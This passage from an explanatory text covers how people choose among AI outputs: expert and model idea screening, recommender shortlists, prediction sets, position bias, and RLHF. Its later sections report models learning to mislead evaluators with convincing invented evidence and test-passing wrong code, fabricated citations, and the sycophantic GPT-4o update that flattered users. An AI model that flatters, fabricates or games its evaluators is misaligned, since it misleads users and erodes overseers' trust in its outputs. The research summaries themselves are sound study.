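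Experts disagree among themselves too. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?*, a version of *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, used 4,191 ideas from 21 contests to train a simple statistical model to screen out ideas that experts considered bad. In a 22nd contest, the company's own experts and a group of outside experts both judged the entries. The model predicted the internal experts' choices better than the outside experts did. This may be only because the model had learned what company experts tend to like, while the outside experts applied their own standards, so the result doesn't show that the model had better judgement.

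The largest study of this kind is *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* by Yang, Borah, Kireyev and colleagues. It covers 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers, nearly 500 per contest on average. Experts at the contest platform scored the entries, and the advertisers later chose finalists. The researchers trained a model on past expert scores and advertisers' choices, and added ratings from a language model.

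When entries were sorted by the combined model's predictions instead of the experts' average score, a reviewer could find every finalist by reading 28.4% fewer submissions. If a reviewer had to read 300 entries to find every finalist in the experts' order, they would have to read about 215 in the model's order.

According to the abstract, the language model contributed only "3.8%" to the reduction, which could mean 3.8 percentage points or 3.8% of the total reduction. Most of the reduction came from giving some experts' scores more weight than others'.

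A small example shows why it helps to give more accurate experts more weight. Suppose one expert's errors are as large as the real spread in quality, another's are twice as large, and the errors are independent. The better expert's scores correlate with quality at 0.71. A plain average of the two experts' scores correlates at only 0.67 because it gives the noisier scores too much influence. Weighting the better expert four to one raises the correlation to 0.75. An organiser needs a record of each expert's past scores and how the scored ideas turned out to set these weights.

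With machine learning alone, the platform could have done without 3 of its 10 experts, and adding the language model's ratings would have raised that number to 5. The experts whose scores the language model could best reproduce were not necessarily the worst, so a platform should not assume that an expert whom AI can imitate adds little.

This study used the sponsors' choices as the right answers. The model found the ideas that sponsors wanted, but nobody knows how many rejected ideas would have made better advertisements. A system trained on past choices also learns the biases in them. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on sales or other results where they exist, but there are no such results for ideas that were never carried out.

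### AI as the selector

AI could also choose ideas by itself. In the 2024 study, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranker was shown pairs of conference papers and correctly identified the one reviewers had accepted 71% of the time. Yet when one of the researchers chose the best 49 AI ideas by hand, only 17 matched the ranker's choices. The expert reviewers gave the hand-picked set a higher average overall score than the ranker's, though nobody had yet carried out the ideas they were judging.

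In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. Their benchmark is unrelated to the design benchmark of the same name. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring the proposals alone, then discussing them in pairs and revising their scores.

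Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one only 53% of the time. A panel could still choose well despite such low agreement. If each judge is right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, two judges will agree 53% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 77% of the time. If the judges share errors, however, their rate of agreement is a poor guide to their accuracy.

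After discussion, overall agreement with researchers in the other pair was 49%, slightly lower than before. It rose to 68% only for the judgements, fewer than one in five, in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion may have helped people notice which of their opinions were well founded. It also corrected simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Because the benchmark has so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

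Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A best-of-N selector also chooses between answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, even though the researchers' instructions told them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' results on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are too few to show how large the problem is, but hiding the question is easy to test elsewhere.

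A reader of the announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little computation and no web search. Both might do better with more time. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation. The benchmark also measures agreement with judgments that experts made before anyone had done the research. Given what happened to the reviewers' favourites in the execution study, even a perfect score would not show that a model can pick ideas that work.

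In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether models can tell if a proposal's method is sound. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Current models showed a persistent optimism bias. A selector with this bias tends to have a high false acceptance rate, which is especially harmful when most of the candidates are bad.

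AI can instead advise human judges and leave the decision to them. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which screeners received an AI recommendation to pass or reject each submission, either alone or with a written rationale. Screeners who saw only the recommendation made better decisions than those without AI. Adding a rationale made screeners follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They also engaged less with the submissions. The effect was strongest for borderline ideas, where a careful human reading would have been most useful.

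## Choosing from a recommender system's shortlist

A recommender system, such as the one behind an online shop, narrows many options to a few, and a person picks one of those. She never sees the rest, so she can't choose the best option if the system leaves it out, whereas a judge who is only advised by an AI system can still choose any option. A shortlist can still lead to better choices than the system or the person would make alone, but mainly when the two make different mistakes.

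### When a shortlist beats both parties

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist. The algorithm ranks n options and shows the top k, and the person picks the one she ranks highest among those k. Both rankings contain errors, and success means picking the best of all n options. If k = 1, the algorithm makes the choice, and if k = n, the person does.

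The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. Each pair of options in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−φ), where φ measures accuracy. At φ = 1, this factor is about 0.37.

Suppose the café owner is looking for a coffee supplier and there are three, which we can call best, middling and worst. At φ = 1, the possible rankings have these probabilities:

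| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best, middling, worst | 0 | 48.6% |
| Best, worst, middling | 1 | 17.9% |
| Middling, best, worst | 1 | 17.9% |
| Middling, worst, best | 2 | 6.6% |
| Worst, best, middling | 2 | 6.6% |
| Worst, middling, best | 3 | 2.4% |

If the algorithm and the owner are equally accurate, each puts the best supplier first 66.5% of the time. Now let the algorithm show its top two. It drops the worst supplier with probability 66.5%, the middling one with probability 24.5% and the best one with probability 9.0%. The owner prefers the best supplier to the middling one 73.1% of the time and to the worst one 84.4% of the time. Their joint chance of success is therefore

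0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693.

Together, the algorithm and the owner do nearly three percentage points better than either does alone. The whole gain comes from shortlists that contain the best and worst suppliers. The algorithm orders these two correctly 73.1% of the time, but the owner does so 84.4% of the time because the algorithm's mistake in keeping the worst supplier doesn't affect her ranking. When the shortlist contains the best and middling suppliers, each orders them correctly 73.1% of the time.

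Donahue and colleagues prove that in this model a shortlist of two always beats either party choosing alone if the parties are equally accurate, their errors are independent and there are at least three options. They find the same pattern in simulations with ten options and a different kind of error, in which each party sees every option's true value plus random noise. But the gain can be small, as in the supplier example, where coverage is 91% and the owner therefore captures only about 11% of the possible improvement over the algorithm's first choice.

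### Anchoring on the displayed order

If the owner sees the suppliers in the algorithm's order, her own ranking may not stay independent of it. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring by letting her ranking vary around a mixture of the true order and the algorithm's. With full anchoring, her ranking is the algorithm's order with her own random errors added.

In the example, a fully anchored owner keeps the algorithm's first choice 73.1% of the time, whether or not it is right. She replaces a right choice with a wrong one in 17.9% of all cases and corrects a wrong one in only 6.6%, so her changes lower the success rate from 66.5% to 55.2%. An independent owner replaces a right choice with a wrong one in about 16% of cases but corrects a wrong one in about 19%.

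Full anchoring makes the joint result worse than the algorithm's alone, regardless of how accurate the two parties are or how many options the person sees, as long as she sees at least two. Even weak anchoring can remove the benefit of working together. In the example, if the owner's ranking gives a weight of one quarter to the algorithm's order and three quarters to the true order, the success rate is 66.1%, slightly below what either party achieves alone. In simulations with five options, the benefit remained if anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short.

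The same problem arises without any psychological bias if the owner relies on the online reviews that the algorithm used to rank the suppliers. Her opinion adds information beyond those reviews if she has tasted the coffee.

An interface can reduce anchoring by showing the shortlist in random order and without scores, but this is a good idea only if the person has some knowledge of her own. Without the ranking, an owner who can't tell the two suppliers apart would have to pick at random and would succeed 45.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% if she could take the algorithm's first choice.

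Alternatively, the person can propose answers before the AI does. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) studies a design in which she proposes a set of answers and the AI refines it. One constraint limits how often the AI may remove a right answer that she proposed, and another requires it to add the right answer often enough when she missed it. The order of the AI's options can't anchor her first proposal because she hasn't seen it yet, but over several rounds the AI's sets can influence her later proposals.

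### When one party is more accurate

A more accurate party can gain from working with a less accurate one, but it matters which of them chooses last. These figures, calculated from the formula in Donahue and colleagues' proof, are for three options and a shortlist of two, with no anchoring:

| Algorithm alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 66.5% | 69.3% | 71.1% |
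| 69.3% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| 66.5% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 74.3% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

Letting a person choose from an algorithm's shortlist gives better results than the more accurate of the two would get alone, as long as the person's lead in accuracy is under about eight percentage points or the algorithm's is under about four. If the algorithm's lead is larger than that, letting the person choose makes the result worse.

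This is because the algorithm only has to get the best option into the top two, which it already does 91% of the time at φ = 1, so making it more accurate adds little. The person has to tell the best option from the other one, and there is more room to improve at that. A non-expert choosing among a strong model's outputs may well be in the situation shown in the last row, where the model's first choice would have been better than hers.

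### Prediction sets

A shortlist of fixed length is too long when the algorithm's confidence is high and may be too short when it is low. A prediction set is a shortlist whose length varies so that it contains the right answer with a stated probability. It is usually built with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of cases with known answers to set the minimum confidence an answer needs to be included.

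Suppose a model assigns probabilities to several possible labels for a picture, and we want sets that contain the right label 90% of the time. We take 99 pictures with known labels, record the probability the model gave each right label, and find the tenth-lowest of these values. If that value is 0.2, the set for a new picture includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The set will often contain just one label when most of the probability is on that label, and may contain several when the probability is more spread out.

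The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the new pictures resemble the sample. But it is an average over all pictures, so the sets could contain the right label 99% of the time for easy pictures and much less often for hard ones.

#### Restricting people to the set

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring experts to choose from a set of answers shortlisted by an algorithm. The experts then don't have to work out when to trust the algorithm, and the designer can adjust how often the set excludes the right answer. The researchers tested the idea only on simulated experts.

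*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a system that gives people a shortlist of labels for a picture. In the study, 2,751 people labelled 1,200 distorted pictures of everyday things such as bears, clocks and bicycles. People choosing freely among all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. One version of the system required people to choose from the shortlist, and the other let them select "Other" and give a label outside it. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting.

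Being able to choose a label outside the set helps only when the set lacks the right label and the person knows it. In the version with "Other", people succeeded this way less often than they got the answer wrong when the set contained the right label. Some of those errors would have happened in the strict version too, since people can also pick a wrong label from the set, so the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence. However, that comparison comes from a task on which the classifier beat unaided people by almost nine points, and restricting someone who knows more than the algorithm might well do harm.

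The researchers also confirmed that people were more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the set included the right label and the picture wasn't too easy.

Restriction also helped in a task with repeated decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out a forest fire one square at a time. An AI agent scored the burning squares from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares that scored close to the best one. With the best cutoff, about 0.1 below the top score, players earned 29.65% more reward than people playing alone and 2.31% more than the AI agent alone. The reward counts squares that catch fire as losses, so the first figure means roughly 30% less damage.

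The optimizer's curse probably inflates the advantage over the AI agent, because Straitouri and colleagues tried 45 settings and reported the best one. But several settings beat the agent, and in a test on a small range of settings around the best one, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The game is also a toy problem, as the researchers acknowledge.

#### Trials that left people free

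In a randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks. They had to name an object in a picture shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group for each task got no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and the last saw a prediction set. Everyone could choose any answer. The last two columns of the table give the improvement in people's accuracy in standard deviations:

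| Task | Model's first choice right | Set contains right answer | Average set size | Set compared with no help | Set compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. If scores varied about as much among people without help, the effect sizes imply that they were right roughly 50% of the time. So the sets helped people considerably, but the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. With that first choice as the baseline, the captured gain is about −33%. The model alone also beat assisted people on names, but on objects even unaided people beat the model.

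Prediction sets helped most when they contained a single label. In those cases, the person only had to accept the model's choice. Part of the benefit of a variable-length shortlist may therefore be that people don't have to choose when they have little to add.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results. The researchers had 600 people label pictures with no help, with the model's first choice, with its top ten, or with a prediction set. On ordinary pictures, people with prediction sets did no better than people given the first choice or the top ten, and sometimes did worse. They did better on pictures that the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, frost and snow, which made the model less reliable.

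The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used a much larger range of labels. About 5% of the sets for ordinary pictures in their pool contained more than 60 labels, though most contained at most one. Their top-one and top-ten lists also showed the model's probability for each label, whereas Cresswell and colleagues withheld both probabilities and order. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each item is, so the person has to find her own way of choosing. On ordinary pictures, where the model's probabilities are fairly reliable, knowing that it gives one label 80% and another 5% is probably more useful than knowing that both made the list.

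#### Leaving out a tempting answer

A shortlist that usually contains the right answer doesn't always lead to the most right choices. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels, A, B and C, which have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. When A is right, the person picks among all three at random. When B or C is right, she picks it 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, so she never confuses B with C.

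She is right 49% of the time when she sees all three labels and 60% of the time when she sees only B and C, even though that shorter list omits A, the most likely label. Without A on the list, she gets every case wrong where A is correct, but she got only a third of those right before. She now gets all the other cases right, because A was the only label she wrongly chose when B or C was correct.

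A conformal set adds labels in the model's order, so it can't include B without A. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, but they give a simple method that does at least as well as conformal prediction, according to an estimate of the person's accuracy. The method needs data on which labels people confuse. In medicine, it would also be hard to defend hiding the most likely diagnosis from a patient because she tends to choose it when it's wrong.

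### Position bias in clicks

Operators of recommender systems often judge options by how many people click on them. But people are more likely to look at the top of a list than the bottom, so a good item in fifth place may get fewer clicks than a mediocre one in first. Researchers call this position bias. Reviewers may likewise pay less attention to files at the end of a code review, whereas people looking at a grid of pictures may focus on the middle.

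In an ordinary list, items near the top are usually better as well as easier to see, so click rates alone can't separate the two causes. Shuffling the results does. Each position then gets items of the same average quality, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains, and any remaining difference in click rates comes from the position. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) estimates the bias at position j as

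click rate at position j ÷ click rate at position 1.

Suppose a site that lists coffee suppliers shuffles its results for a week. Visitors click on the supplier in first position 10% of the time and the one in fifth position 2.5% of the time. The fifth position therefore has a propensity of 0.25, meaning visitors are a quarter as likely to look at it as at the first.

The site then returns to its normal order. Over 1,000 visits, the first supplier gets 80 clicks and the fifth gets 30. Inverse propensity weighting divides each item's clicks by the propensity of its position, which gives 80/1 = 80 for the first supplier and 30/0.25 = 120 for the fifth. After this correction, the fifth supplier appears 1.5 times as appealing as the first. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied this method, borrowed from the analysis of observational studies, to training ranking systems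 on clicks. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes the result as giving less weight to clicks at the top of the list and more to clicks lower down.

The correction can do harm if the propensities are wrong. If the site had estimated them from click rates in its normal order, it might have given the fifth position a propensity of 0.1, which is too low because the suppliers there are worse as well as harder to see. A supplier with 15 clicks in fifth place would then score 150 instead of the correct 60, and overtake the first supplier's 80. *Position bias in features* (2024) found that weights based on ordinary click rates consistently performed worse than no correction. Even correct weights can give erratic results when position bias is strong, because one accidental click at a propensity of 0.02 counts as 50.

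Shuffling gives some visitors worse results while it lasts. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes ways to avoid shuffling, including comparing data from several ranking systems that put the same item in different places. Shuffling does much less harm where users expect no particular order. For example, a tool that shows four drafts of a poster could shuffle them every time and record which position the user picks.

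*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) examined clicks on shuffled lists from Sowiport and JabRef, two services that recommend academic papers. Among lists that received any clicks, 93% on Sowiport and 81% on JabRef received exactly one. The lack of clicks on the other items doesn't show that users looked at them and rejected them.

The simple correction also assumes that people who look at an item judge it on its merits. But the owner may anchor on the first supplier, trusting it more because it comes first, even after reading the whole list. Correcting for that requires a more detailed model of how people click. Even a corrected click rate still measures appeal, which matters for systems that learn from clicks and votes, because a plausible error can be appealing in any position.

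### How many options to show

Choice overload is the idea that more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) combined 99 observations from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that reliably change the effect of a larger set: how complex the set is, how difficult the decision is, how uncertain people are about what they want, and what they are trying to achieve by looking.

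These findings conflict less than they seem to. The effects in the earlier analysis varied widely around their average, as one would expect if large sets help in some situations and do harm in others. The analyses differ mainly on whether anyone can predict which will happen. Scheibehenne and colleagues found several conditions that might matter but none sufficient to produce overload, while the later analysis found its four factors reliable.

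Neither result gives a maximum number of candidates, and both analyses concern motivation and satisfaction more than correctness. But if the later analysis is right, a non-expert choosing among long AI-written contracts is more at risk of overload than someone choosing a poster. The options are complex, the decision is difficult, and she may have little idea of what she needs.

If the goal is a correct choice, the best number of options to show depends on how often the shortlist contains a right answer and how often the person picks it when it does. Suppose a shortlist of three contains a right answer 90% of the time, and the person picks it in 80% of those cases. She then succeeds 72% of the time. If a shortlist of five contains a right answer 95% of the time, it is worth showing only if she picks that answer in more than about 76% of those cases.

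Cresswell and colleagues tested this trade-off on the emotion task by comparing the original sets with longer ones built to contain the right answer equally often. People's accuracy was 59.1% with the original sets, which averaged 2.49 labels, and 56.9% with the longer sets, which averaged 2.77. The comparison was not part of their registered plan, and the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the larger study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez.

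Two or three candidates are therefore a sensible starting point when each takes effort to judge, and an operator should add more only if they include right answers that the first few lack. A tool can also vary the number, showing one candidate when the model is reliably confident and several when it isn't. This requires testing the model's confidence on cases with known answers, because if the model is confident but wrong, the person will see only a wrong answer and have no alternative to choose.

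## Training models on what people choose

When the café owner picks a poster with the wrong date, she spoils one print run. If the developer trains the model on her pick, it also affects the posters later users see. The usual way to train on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

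The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A plausible error that wins comparisons therefore gets a high reward, and training makes similar errors more common.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stays flat

Suppose a model answers half its tasks correctly and can't solve the other half, where 80% of its answers are plainly wrong and 20% are wrong but persuasive. A user accepts 80% of right answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. Her false acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40%, so her acceptance ratio is 80% / 40% = 2.

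Now suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by the rate at which she accepts it, then rescales the probabilities for each task so that they add up to 1:

| Training rounds | Persuasive share of wrong answers | f | Acceptance ratio | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 1.6 | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% | 1.3 | 71% | 50% |
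| 3 | 83% | 71% | 1.1 | 76% | 50% |

Approval rises by 16 percentage points, which a developer could mistake for progress, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 67% to 53%. The user judges each kind of answer as she did before, but she now sees more wrong answers that look right to her.

Training does help on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Suppose that on one task 50% of its answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasive but wrong. Under the same rule, accuracy rises towards 83% as the plainly wrong answers disappear. But f also rises, towards 80%, so the acceptance ratio falls to 1. At that point, more of her ratings can't improve the model, because she accepts the remaining wrong answers as often as right ones.

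*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Let r be the reward and β the strength of the training. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few very highly rated flattering answers can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward. The change is small if the model almost always corrected the user before training. A similar condition applies to best-of-N with a reward model, which involves no retraining.

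Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreement. It stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. Developers can use this kind of penalty only against known faults that they can detect automatically.

### Evidence that training can make errors more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in two small models, now long out of date. They trained the models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which.

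One model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choices. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own tests.

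The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
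| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator judged correct. The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings.

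With the reward model trained on public votes, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. If about half the answers were right, the evaluators' acceptance ratio fell from about 1.4 to just above 1. This estimate is rough because the false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

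Wrong answers from the trained models had fewer of the faults that people notice quickly. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its evidence was more convincing, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies were subtler. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and less likely to contain code that would obviously crash on unusual inputs. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

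Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correctness. Accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

#### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the original paper's training code. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

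Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the reward model trained on public votes. After they switched to a newer model and gave both models the full passages, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and changed nothing else, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

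Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage from one reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The first reason is relevant because non-experts often can't check an answer against its source. But a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment shows that RLHF can produce errors that fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does.

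#### Invented citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 12 saved versions of openly available models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the base models.

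Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without data on which sources existed. It favoured the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more sources. But the study did not vary the reward during training, so it can't show that rewards caused the fabrication. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they couldn't accurately provide. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but the data did not support this.

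Training a model on people's choices may encourage or discourage it from padding answers with citations, depending on who does the choosing. Miroyan and colleagues found that visitors to a public site rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. But in the PhD-level dataset that Hou and colleagues analysed, annotators preferred answers with fewer citations and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list.

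### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, lets anyone submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers have used the votes to train models and the rankings to advertise them, so voters' habits can influence both.

One such habit is favoring longer answers. Zhao and colleagues give a length coefficient of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, between those for SciArena's researchers and Search Arena's visitors. In a separate experiment, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved evaluations by language models but made no significant difference to those by crowdworkers.

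#### How style control works

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a correction. They add the difference in style between two answers to the formula that predicts the vote:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference.

For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, because 20 tokens are a larger share of the combined length when the answers are short.

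Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and always writes answers three times as long, which gives a style difference of 0.5. If γ, estimated from all the votes, is 0.8, length alone predicts a 60% win rate for A. Style control would then rate the two models as equally strong.

The correction also covers headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. When Li and colleagues applied it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

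Arena later added emojis and tone to the features it controls for in its rankings. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Controlling for emojis and tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may win because it explains more, in which case style control discounts some real quality. Style control also can't correct for errors that don't affect the style features it measures, so a short, plain answer would keep all the votes it won with an invented statistic.

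#### The dispute over private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-N with whole models as candidates, and the optimizer's curse applies because the top-scoring version probably benefited from some luck.

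To demonstrate this, the researchers, many of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from this noise.

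The size of the benefit was also in dispute. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested large gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that these results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

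A rough calculation supports a modest figure. The identical copies had intervals of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. With that error, the formula for quality by degree gives an overestimate of about 22 points for the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. More votes per variant would reduce the overestimate.

New votes after a model's release correct for luck in its earlier score, but not for voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. If voters preferred the first because it was more cheerful, they would still prefer it after release. Arena argues that helping developers find their best models is good for everyone. That is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers.

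Arena also rejected the charge of secret favouritism. It said it had published its policy in March 2024 on testing unreleased models, and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Singh and colleagues also found that adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges the answers on this benchmark, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

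### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the ratings' effect. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI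 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

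A preference for flattery could affect both the user ratings that helped train the model and users' reactions to the trained model, so those reactions were not an independent check. The expert testers' judgments were closer to independent. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests looked good.

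### Helping people judge

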